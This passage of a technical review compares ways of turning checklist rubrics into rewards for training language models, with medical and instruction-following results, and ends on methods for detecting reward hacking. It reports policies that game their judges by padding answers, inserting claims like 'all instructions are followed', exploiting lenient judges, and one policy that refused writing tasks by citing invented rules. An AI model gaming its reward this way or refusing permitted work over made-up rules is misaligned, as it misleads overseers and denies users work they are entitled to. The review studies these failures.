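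The benchmark scores allow a fairer comparison.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | Llama3.1-8B, BiGGen Bench | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | Llama3.1-8B, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| One-pass checklist | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| RRD, weights from a language model | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
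| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

Both one-pass and RRD checklists were written with sample responses. On BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended tasks, the better items added about 2 points and whitening added 1.5 to 2.5. On HealthBench-Hard, the better items added less than a point and whitening added about 1.6. The scores are reported without their spread across training seeds, so small differences may be due to chance, but whitening scored highest in every column.

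### Rubric Response Theory

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), a method from Yazdani and colleagues, uses what the items have in common, instead of trying to remove it, to estimate how good an answer is. It adapts item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. RRT treats each rollout as a student and each checklist item as a question.

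The model assumes that rollout $i$ has a single hidden quality $z_i$ and passes item $j$ with probability

$$P(c_{ij}=1 \mid z_i) = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which half of answers pass. The discrimination $a_j$ controls how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality, so an item with low discrimination reveals little about it. The reward is the most probable value of $z_i$ given all the verdicts, starting from a standard normal prior.

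A small neural network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the item. At each training step, the method estimates the quality of the current rollouts, then adjusts the network so that its predictions better fit the verdicts.

In the fever example, suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, the referral has difficulty 1 and the three easier items have difficulty −1. P's inferred quality is then −0.75, while Q's is 0.24. P gets credit for meeting the hard item, but failing three easy ones is stronger evidence of a poor answer. If the referral's discrimination rises to 3, P's inferred quality is higher than Q's, at 0.46 to 0.35. The model can therefore favor the referral, but only if meeting it reliably indicates the quality that the other items measure, regardless of the referral's medical importance.

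Because RRT's reward isn't a weighted sum, an item that every rollout meets can still change the gaps between inferred qualities, whereas it cancels out of an ordinary checklist reward under GRPO. RRT can also give different rewards to answers that meet the same number of items, because the reward depends on which items they meet. If RRT used the logistic curve, a common alternative to $\Phi$, the order of the rewards would depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the items each answer meets.

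In the comparison that also covered POW3R and DIVA, with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, RRT earned the most points, 75.5% of those available, compared with 74.7% for POW3R and 73.8% for GRPO with fixed weights. Yazdani and colleagues also sorted the items in the medical and science datasets into four difficulty levels, and RRT led ordinary GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points at every level except the easiest in one dataset. The advantage disappeared with other policies. RRT met 59.2% of items against 59.4% for GRPO with Qwen3.5-2B, and 53.8% against 53.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. As before, each figure comes from a single training run.

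The difference in length was more consistent, with RRT's typical answers shorter than GRPO's in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset. With Qwen3.5-2B, the average of the four datasets' median lengths grew by 22% under RRT and by 134% under GRPO, while the scores were nearly the same. The shorter answers may be RRT's most useful result, given the link between length and false claims. But nobody counted the false claims in these answers, and the experiments don't show why RRT's were shorter.

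RRT can also save judging time by judging the most informative items first and skipping the rest, because one verdict helps to predict others. When it judged half the items, it earned 73.9% of the points, about the same as ordinary GRPO with every item judged, and training steps took 24% to 29% less time. However, the method may skip a checklist's one critical item, because it selects items for what they reveal about overall quality.

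### Where the independence assumption fails

RRT assumes that an answer's verdicts are independent once its quality is known. Two versions of the same item violate this assumption, because the second adds almost no new evidence but RRT counts it in full. Yazdani and colleagues found that the fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of items. The rest was concentrated in pairs with similar wording. Among the most similar pairs, 14% to 24% showed excess dependence, compared with the 10% to 12% expected by chance. Among the least similar pairs, the rate was close to chance.

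A judge error shared across items also violates the assumption. In a test on fixed rollouts, Yazdani and colleagues corrupted some verdicts and measured how close the resulting advantages stayed to those from a simple count of the original verdicts. They fitted the difficulty and discrimination separately for each checklist. When errors fell on a random 30% of the items, RRT beat a simple count of the corrupted verdicts by 5.1 points on average. When the judge became more lenient toward longer answers, RRT did worse than the simple count in all 19 combinations tested, by an average of 1.2 points.

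RRT can give less weight to an item whose verdicts don't fit the others. But if leniency raises scores on many items together, their verdicts fit each other, and the model counts the leniency as quality. The average loss was small, but these rollouts were fixed, and a policy in training could respond to the leniency by writing longer answers.

### Opposite treatments of the same correlation

In the fever example, whitening cuts the weight of each easier item to 0.62 because the three agree, while item response theory can raise their influence for the same reason. If 0.8 is the correlation between the normal variables underlying the verdicts, a model fitted to these verdicts alone gives each easier item a discrimination of $\sqrt{0.8/0.2} = 2$. The referral doesn't correlate with them, so its discrimination is close to zero. The estimate of quality then depends almost entirely on the three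 easier items. RRT, however, pulls discriminations toward 1 and predicts them from text, which should reduce this effect.

Whitening can also give an item too little weight. If an item correlates at 0.5 with each of three items that don't correlate with one another, its whitened weight is zero. At higher correlations the weight is negative, so the reward penalizes an answer for meeting the item.

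If the items agree because they all reflect quality, one should rely on the agreement, as RRT does. If they agree because of overlap or a shared judge error, one should discount it, as whitening does. The theory behind whitening makes this distinction correctly, because $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the errors after removing the effect of which answer is truly better.

The estimate in Shen and colleagues' appendix doesn't keep the two apart. It uses the covariance of the raw item scores, which needs no labels. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, this covariance is

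$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y) = \mu\mu^\top + \Sigma$$

The first term is agreement due to quality, and only the second is shared error. Ten items that are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, have a raw pairwise correlation of 0.5. Whitening would treat them as highly redundant, although they are nearly ideal.

Whitening does no harm when all the items correlate equally, because they all get the same weight. But if one of the ten items has almost random verdicts, it doesn't correlate with the others. Its whitened weight is therefore 1, while each of the nine good items gets 0.45. With these weights, the error bound is 12%, compared with 3% under equal weights. Whitening based on the errors alone would have given the good items more weight than the random one.

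The mixing matters less when each item is only slightly informative. An item that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.2, so quality adds only 0.04 to its correlation with an equally accurate item. The average correlations Yazdani and colleagues measured are about this small, which may be why whitening improved results despite the flaw in the estimate.

RRT can predict a missing verdict from the others better than their simple average can, and Yazdani and colleagues present this as support for the model. But good prediction shows only that the verdicts have something in common, which could be an error by the judge. For example, the verdicts would also be predictable if the judge were more lenient whenever an answer sounded confident.

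Separating answer quality from judge error requires correct labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting any reliability figure for a judge's scores next to the same figure for expert labels, along with the rates of wrong yeses and wrong noes on each item. The same comparison would work for correlations. If two items correlate at 0.3 in the judge's verdicts and at 0.1 in the experts' verdicts on the same answers, the difference probably comes from the judge.

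Neither Shen and colleagues nor Yazdani and colleagues measured reward hacking. Their policies improved on the benchmarks they used, but neither study tracked how often an independent judge rejected newly earned credit. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 both supplied the training verdicts and scored the final answers.

The two methods would probably respond differently if the policy learned a phrase that fools the judge on several items. Shen and colleagues set the weights when they build the checklist, so the weights can't reflect a correlation that appears during training. RRT keeps updating during training. As the phrase spreads, scores on the affected items would become more correlated, and the model could raise those items' discrimination, which would increase the reward for the phrase.

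## Combining the items: sums, groups that must all hold, and single overall scores

Most of the methods described so far weight the items and add them up. In any such sum, a response can make up for failing one item by doing well on others. Designers can instead require that several items all be met, count some items only when another is met, or have the judge read the whole checklist and give one score.

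### What meeting an item earns

Suppose the policy meets item $i$ with probability $p_i$, and let $W$ be the total weight. Under a sum, the expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / W$, so

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}$$

The gain from meeting an item more often depends only on its weight, not on how hard the item is or what else the answer contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this makes the easiest items the best targets. Deciding how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning, but it can earn the same points as a reminder to drink fluids, which takes almost none. The argument is about what the reward favours and doesn't prove that GRPO will learn to target the easiest items.

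Now put the items into groups, and let a group count only if the answer meets every item in it. Each group $G$ carries the combined weight $w_G$ of its items. If the policy meets the items independently of each other,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_G}{W} \prod_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

When a group scores only if all its items hold, meeting one item adds little to the expected score unless the rest of the group is likely to hold. Suppose there are 28 items of equal weight, each met independently half the time. Under a sum, meeting one item adds 1/28, or 0.036. With four groups of seven, it adds on average a quarter of $0.5^6$, or 0.004. Inserting a single fact therefore adds almost nothing unless it supplies the last missing item in a group, which adds the group's whole weight.

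Within a group, the item that the policy meets least often has the largest gain, because the product leaves out its own low probability. An item's individual weight has no separate effect, because the formula uses only the group's total weight.

Whether grouping helps the critical item depends on which other items are in its group. In the fever example, suppose the policy includes the referral 20% of the time, hydration 90%, taking the temperature 80% and warning signs 50%. One possible grouping pairs the referral with warning signs, and hydration with temperature. Another rule is a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if the referral is missing and otherwise leaves the sum unchanged. The table shows how much the expected reward, out of 100 points, increases when the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet a given item.

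| Item | Sum | Two groups | One group | Referral as gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Hydration | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Temperature | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Warning signs | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With two groups, the referral adds less to the score than it did under the sum, and slightly less than taking the temperature does. With a single group, the referral is by far the best target, because the gate makes the other items almost irrelevant until the response includes it.

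The four rollouts from the first section show the same thing. P contains only the referral, Q contains the other three items, R contains all four, and S contains none.

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Advantage of P | Advantage of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.455 | 0.545 | 1 | 0 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Two groups | 0 | 0.364 | 1 | 0 | −0.83 | +0.06 |
| One group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
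| Referral as gate | 0.455 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.22 | −0.88 |

No grouping of these four items puts P ahead of Q. If the referral shares a group with any other item, P scores 0. If it has a group to itself, P scores 5/11, but Q meets the other three items and scores 6/11. Only the gate ranks P, which sends the parent to a doctor, above Q, which doesn't.

R still has the largest advantage under every rule, so the choice of rule matters most when the policy never writes an answer like R. With eight answers like P and eight like Q, the two groups push the policy away from the referral, as the sum does, while the gate pushes it toward the referral. The single group gives every answer zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

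### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured how training on a summed checklist reward affects medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical checklists, with three seeds and Doubao-mini as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

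Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who followed only the usual HealthBench score would have seen steady improvement.

Given the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained 4B policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case. One requires that the referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the answer either to seek the information it needs or to cover the likely scenarios. In another case, the advice to call 911 appeared only after 2,165 characters.

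In these answers, the policy sometimes included the critical advice but buried it, which no item on the training checklist forbade. This doesn't quite fit the description of compensation, where a policy leaves out the critical item and earns the points elsewhere, like Q.

The size of the drop depends on which model judges it. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, Doubao-lite, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores on everything, but they also showed appropriateness falling by more than half, from 33.7 to 14.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

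### Testing a reward before training

The researchers also looked for the bad incentive without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They tested three rewards this way: the sum, the same items in groups, and ProRubric, their proposed method.

| Edit | Sum | Same items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
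| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only its topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, merely mentioning something on the checklist raises an answer's score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowers it by about as much as a paraphrase raises it. An answer that adds the mention and deletes the advice still scores higher than the original. This test needs only a few hundred answers and a judge, so a developer could run it on any checklist before paying for training.

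Grouping removes the reward for bare mentions, as the formula predicts, but it doesn't increase the penalty for omitting the key advice. Deleting that advice lowers the score by 0.8 points with grouped items and by 0.9 under the sum. This is probably because most groups containing the key advice had already failed on another item and had no more points to lose. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for padding but doesn't protect the key advice as a gate would.

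### Keeping the items and changing how they combine

ProRubric sorts the 20 to 30 items for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the steps of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, arranging tests and deciding where the patient should go. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does this once, before training. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the group fails whatever else the answer contains. The training judge then gives one verdict per group.

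One prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 checklist items form four groups, with weights of 59 for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't recommend urgent evaluation, makes the situation sound non-urgent, or omits the advice not to eat or drink.

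ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so an answer that fails the emergency group and passes the others earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. An answer that passes only the emergency group earns 25%. Grouping reduces the number of scores that can compensate for each other from 32 to four, but the other groups can still make up for a failure in the emergency group, which is the most important.

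The researchers trained the 4B policy with several variants to find out what drives the results. Each row for a trained policy is an average over three seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
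| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, reweighted items | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

The third row best isolates the effect of the sum, because only the grouping changes and the items keep their exact wording. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and its worst seed (31.9) scored higher than the sum's best (28.4). With the 8B policy, grouping also recovered 11.4 points. Summing the items therefore causes part of the loss.

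A version of ProRubric that scored each group on a four-level scale reached 36.3, about the same as the strict version, so strictness doesn't seem to be what helps. In all the better variants, the judge never scores an item alone.

Shorter answers barely helped, which suggests that length isn't the main cause. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so we can't tell from this test what would happen at the original length. A better comparison limited both policies to 2,048 tokens. Judging without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to those of the policy trained with the sum in 83% of the medical pairs with a clear winner.

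The reweighting test tripled the weight of critical items, removed formatting and duplicate items, and gave a negative weight to items that asked for needless tests. Critical items made up 13.5% of the list. If the original weights were about equal, tripling them raised the critical items' share to roughly 38%, so the other items together still outweighed them. The result shows that moderate reweighting fails, but the test didn't try a weight so heavy that passing other items couldn't make up for failing a critical one.

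The strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, mostly because it kept the policy from learning much. The two rewards differed more clearly under a weaker penalty. ProRubric then scored 48.0 in appropriateness and 30.5 in coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. The researchers acknowledge that they chose to emphasize such settings after seeing the results.

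Training by imitation did better than any of these rewards. RubricHub includes sample answers, each chosen from six for having the highest checklist score. A policy finetuned on them scored 66.3 in appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Using a checklist to choose among six answers therefore seems to do little harm, while optimizing against it for hundreds of steps does a lot. But imitation lowered performance elsewhere. For example, the 8B policy lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, whereas it gained about 7 when trained with either the sum or ProRubric.

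### One overall score

The simplest alternative to a formula is to have the judge give one overall rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. It did better than their explicit version, which used weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. They concluded that fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

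Compensation also depends on having easy items to collect, and a list of only the essential items has fewer of them. When Gunjal and colleagues tried such a list, the HealthBench score was 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full list. HealthBench itself rewards coverage, so this comparison can't show whether the shorter list produced more appropriate answers.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the overall score matched ProRubric at 4B and slightly exceeded it at 8B (47.6 against 45.8), with no grouping or rewriting. This is weaker evidence against the sum than it looks, because some of the overall score's advantage may come from the judge considering things the checklist leaves out, rather than from a better way of combining the items. In the editing test, adding an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the overall score by 4.5 points, although no item forbade it. With the grouped items,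 the same edit lowered the score by 1.4 points.

An overall score also loses much of the benefit of a checklist, because nobody can see which items earned the points or how the judge weighed them. This makes wrong verdicts on single items harder to find. Policies can also hack overall ratings. The policy described earlier, which learned to refuse writing tasks by citing invented rules, was trained with a judge that gave overall ratings, although that judge had no checklist for each prompt.

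### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate policies for three other domains and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge their answers on four general questions: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids repetition and unhelpful material, and separates what is supported from what is uncertain. The table shows the change from the untrained model, averaged over three seeds.

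| Domain | Untrained score | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original items recovered as much as ProRubric did, which suggests that the sum caused the loss. In science, ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites items, recovered 7.5 points, while grouping the original items, rewriting them one by one and asking for an overall score each recovered at most 3.2. The science items require specific steps, such as deriving a threshold energy, and a response that only named a step earned nothing for it under the sum. The policy could still gain by adding real but unrequested material.

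The researchers explain the differences between domains by how much each checklist rewards unrequested material. This fits medicine, where such material raised the reward by 22.7 points, but not writing, where it raised the reward by 18.9 points, far more than the 10.8 in science, and yet the answers improved. Length and elaboration may be welcome in an essay or a story. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the subject from other differences between the checklists. Science prompts had 7.5 items, including some penalties, while prompts in the other domains had 27 to 32 positive items.

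ProRubric scored slightly lower than the sum on ResearchQA (61.1 against 62.9), a test of literature questions where users want a complete list. Across all seven benchmarks, it led by an average of 1.3 points with the 4B policy.

### Why ProRubric stays below the untrained model

In medicine, ProRubric's appropriateness of 36.8 is still 17 points below the model's score before training. In a repeat of the runs, the sum-trained policy's appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while ProRubric's fell only to 50.3. By step 300, though, ProRubric's had dropped to 35.3. ProRubric makes the decline slower and smaller but doesn't prevent it.

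The researchers attribute this to the fact that group scores are still added together, so more material can complete more groups. Their editing tests suggest that the incentive to add material may even be stronger than when item scores are simply summed. Under ProRubric, naming an item earned 2.2 points, which they report as 6% of what real but unrequested material earned. That implies about 37 points for such material, compared with 22.7 under the simple sum. ProRubric seems to have replaced a reward for shallow padding with a larger reward for substantial padding. This is an improvement, but it still leads to answers three times as long as the original ones.

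Judges without a checklist disagree about whether ProRubric is better than the untrained model. In pairs with a clear winner, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 80.2% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it 33.1% of the time.

### The sum or the missing items?

Mahmoud and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal but suggested a different cause, namely that their checklists rewarded added content and hardly penalized faults. They called adding targeted negative items a natural next step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* claims that the medical items "are not to blame", because the same items do less damage when combined differently.

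An experiment in that paper's appendix undermines this claim. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table shows the effect on appropriateness in medicine.

| How the items combine | Original items | With the added item |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

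Adding the new item and keeping the sum recovers 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 points from grouping the original items. Changing how the items are combined adds 9 to 11 points with or without the new item, and the new item adds 6 to 8 points whichever rule is used. The two changes appear to fix largely separate problems, so each explanation is partly right.

The researchers leave the added item out of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the physician criteria that define appropriateness, which is a fair reason. But this overlap supports Mahmoud and colleagues on the cause, since it means the original checklists lacked something physicians look for. The new item also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, so a lighter item might have achieved less.

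The added item might achieve more with a more accurate judge. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of the rejections it rechecked as unjustified. The training judge's verdicts depended mainly on extra material and hardly at all on missing advice. Adding checklist terms to an answer raised the share marked unmet to 81.7%, while deleting the answer's key sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

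ProRubric's failure clauses also make the two explanations hard to separate, because a clause against delaying urgent care adds a new requirement as well as changing how the old ones are combined. Removing the clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

Even with both repairs, appropriateness reached only 43 to 44, about 10 points below the untrained model. Judge errors may account for some of the remaining gap. On 27.5% of the physician criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. After training with the sum, that share was 44% to 46%. If the training judge was lenient in the same way, the policy may have learned to write answers that benefit from that leniency, which neither repair addresses.

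### When every item must hold

An all-or-nothing reward treats the whole checklist as a single group. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Its benchmark has more than 1,600 conversations with expert-written checklists, which average 6 to 10 items depending on the category. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model met every item.

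| Training reward | Single request | Instructions over many turns | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Share of items met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

(The paper gives 55.7 as the average in the third row, but the three columns average 52.8.) The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but it also had an advantage because the benchmark counts only answers that meet every item. The ordinary reward did much better on instructions spread over many turns, and the mixed reward came last rather than between the other two. These uneven results give only weak support to strict rewards in general.

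Strict rewards suit this task. If someone asks for five hikes in order of length with bold headings, an answer that ignores the order has failed, and extra hikes don't make up for it. The lists are also short enough for the policy to succeed sometimes. If a policy meets each item 80% of the time, independently, it meets all eight items on a list in 17% of its answers, and a group of 16 rollouts will almost always include a success. For a 26-item medical list, the rate is 0.3%, and about 95% of 16-rollout groups would contain no success to learn from. ProRubric with a single group had a milder form of this problem, since 63% to 66% of its rollout groups received identical rewards.

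Judge errors also have different effects when every item must pass. If the judge wrongly rejects 4% of the items an answer meets, a perfect answer passes an eight-item list 72% of the time and a 26-item list only 35% of the time. If the judge wrongly accepts an item, the answer gains nothing unless the judge also passes all the others.

He and colleagues saw reward hacking early on, when the policy began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They trained a judge on human verdicts and added two items to every list, one against oddities such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that are cut short. They report that this solved the problem, but they relied on reading examples rather than measuring how often hacking occurred. Under an all-or-nothing reward, failing either item reduces the score to zero, whereas in a sum of 26 items the policy could ignore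 both and lose less than a tenth of the points.

### Items that depend on other items

A gate makes some items conditional on another, and Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, extended the idea to a graph of such conditions. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A language model draws the graph once for each checklist. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for item $i$, the adjusted score is

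$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the items that $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains when item $j$ is unmet. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when item $i$ applies only if $j$ holds. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

If the referral is a strong prerequisite for the other three items in the fever example, Q scores 1.2/11, or 0.11, and P keeps its 0.455. Even if the referral is only a weak prerequisite, P scores higher, at 0.455 to Q's 0.33. The method might not create these links, though, because the referral takes medical priority over the other items but isn't logically required for them. For example, advice about fluids is correct whether or not the answer sends the parent to a doctor.

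Lv and colleagues trained two policies and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum, with the conditions written into the items | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Partial discounts | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates, which remove all of an item's credit when its prerequisite is unmet, did worse than having no conditions. Lv and colleagues think this is because a noisy verdict on one item removes valid credit on others. In cases that people had labelled as meeting both items, hard gates kept 23% of the dependent item's credit, while the partial discounts kept 65%.

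In the third row, writing the conditions into the items while leaving the sum unchanged produced a little over half of the improvement. Here too, better items and a better rule for combining them each seem to contribute. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't supply a requirement the checklist never mentions.

Hard gates work much better when the gate itself is reliable. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied policies that receive one reward for the main goal and another for something easier, such as a correct answer and a short one. In their model, a policy can pursue either goal. An answer that pursues the easy goal always achieves it and achieves the main one too with probability $\eta$. An answer that pursues the main goal achieves both with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it achieves the main goal alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing if that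 fails. Let $f(1,0)$ be the reward for achieving only one goal, whichever it is, and $f(0,0)$ the reward for achieving neither. The expected reward for pursuing the easy goal is then higher by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. Li and colleagues proved that, in that case, an idealized version of GRPO always ends up optimizing the easy goal, even if the policy initially favours the main one.

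Unequal weights help only if they make up for the difference in difficulty. In this model, the main goal's weight times $\rho$ must exceed the easy goal's weight. In the fever checklist, if the policy gets the referral right only half the time when it tries, the referral needs a weight above 12, rather than above 6, to outweigh the other three items. On hard prompts, GRPO can undo the effect of even a sufficient weight. When no rollout in a group achieves the main goal, dividing by the standard deviation gives the easy reward its full effect, however small its weight.

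Li and colleagues instead give the easy reward only when the answer achieves the main goal. They proved that, with this gate, the same idealized training always ends up optimizing for the main goal, as long as success is possible. They tested the rules on mathematics problems with two easy rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

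| Reward | 1.7B, short | 1.7B, negative | 4B, short | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Both required | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Gate on correctness | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

The equal sum ruined the policies in every column, and a 9-to-1 weighting prevented this in only one column. Requiring both goals also failed. Correct but long solutions earned nothing, so the policies learned to guess in a few tokens and were occasionally right. P has the same problem when the referral shares a group with the warning signs, because the group gives no credit for meeting only the important half. The gate kept most of the accuracy, and the 4B policy's solutions were still 44% shorter than when only correctness was rewarded.

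In these experiments, a program checked correctness and the easy rewards were artificial signals rather than checklist items, so the results apply only partly to checklists. In the baby's fever example, a language model would have to decide whether an answer passes the gate. If it accepts the vague "see someone if you are worried" from earlier, adding that phrase to Q raises the score from 6 to 11 points under the sum, but from 0 to 11 under the gate.

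## Detecting reward hacking during training and reducing it

If a judge accepts a vague phrase as an urgent referral, a policy can exploit that error no matter how the item scores are combined. Developers therefore also need to detect this exploitation, preferably early enough to stop the run. They can't detect it from the training reward, because the reward rises whether or not the answers improve.

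### Comparing the two judges over time

The most direct check is to have a stronger judge grade the policy's answers at regular intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical checklists. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Both judges graded answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations that shares no prompts with the training set.

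The reference score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The reference score then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while the judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44.

A gap between the training judge's score and the reference judge's score is weak evidence of reward hacking, because a lenient training judge also overrates a policy that isn't exploiting it. But constant leniency can't make the reference score fall while the training score rises, so Yang and colleagues treat that divergence as the sign of hacking. They acknowledge that it could also occur because the reference judge's errors change as the answers change.

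A second measure is the share of items that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects. If all items count equally, the two measures are linked:

$$\text{gap} = \text{share credited only by the training judge} - \text{share credited only by the reference judge}$$

In an unweighted count at step 600, these shares were 41.5% and 2.5%, a gap of 39 points. With a judge this lenient, the two measures give almost the same total, but the second also shows which items earned undeserved credit. The exploitation rate described earlier restricts the second measure to items that the policy has just started to get credit for.

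### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy writes with and without the checklist in view:

1. Put the checklist in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer with the checklist in view. Call it $\ell^{\text{list}}$.
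3. Remove the checklist and compute the same average for the same answer, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Average the difference over all $N$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{list}}(o_{ij})\big]$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the checklist in its prompt. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the checklist and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less likely without the checklist. A gap near zero means the policy now writes much the same answers without the checklist.

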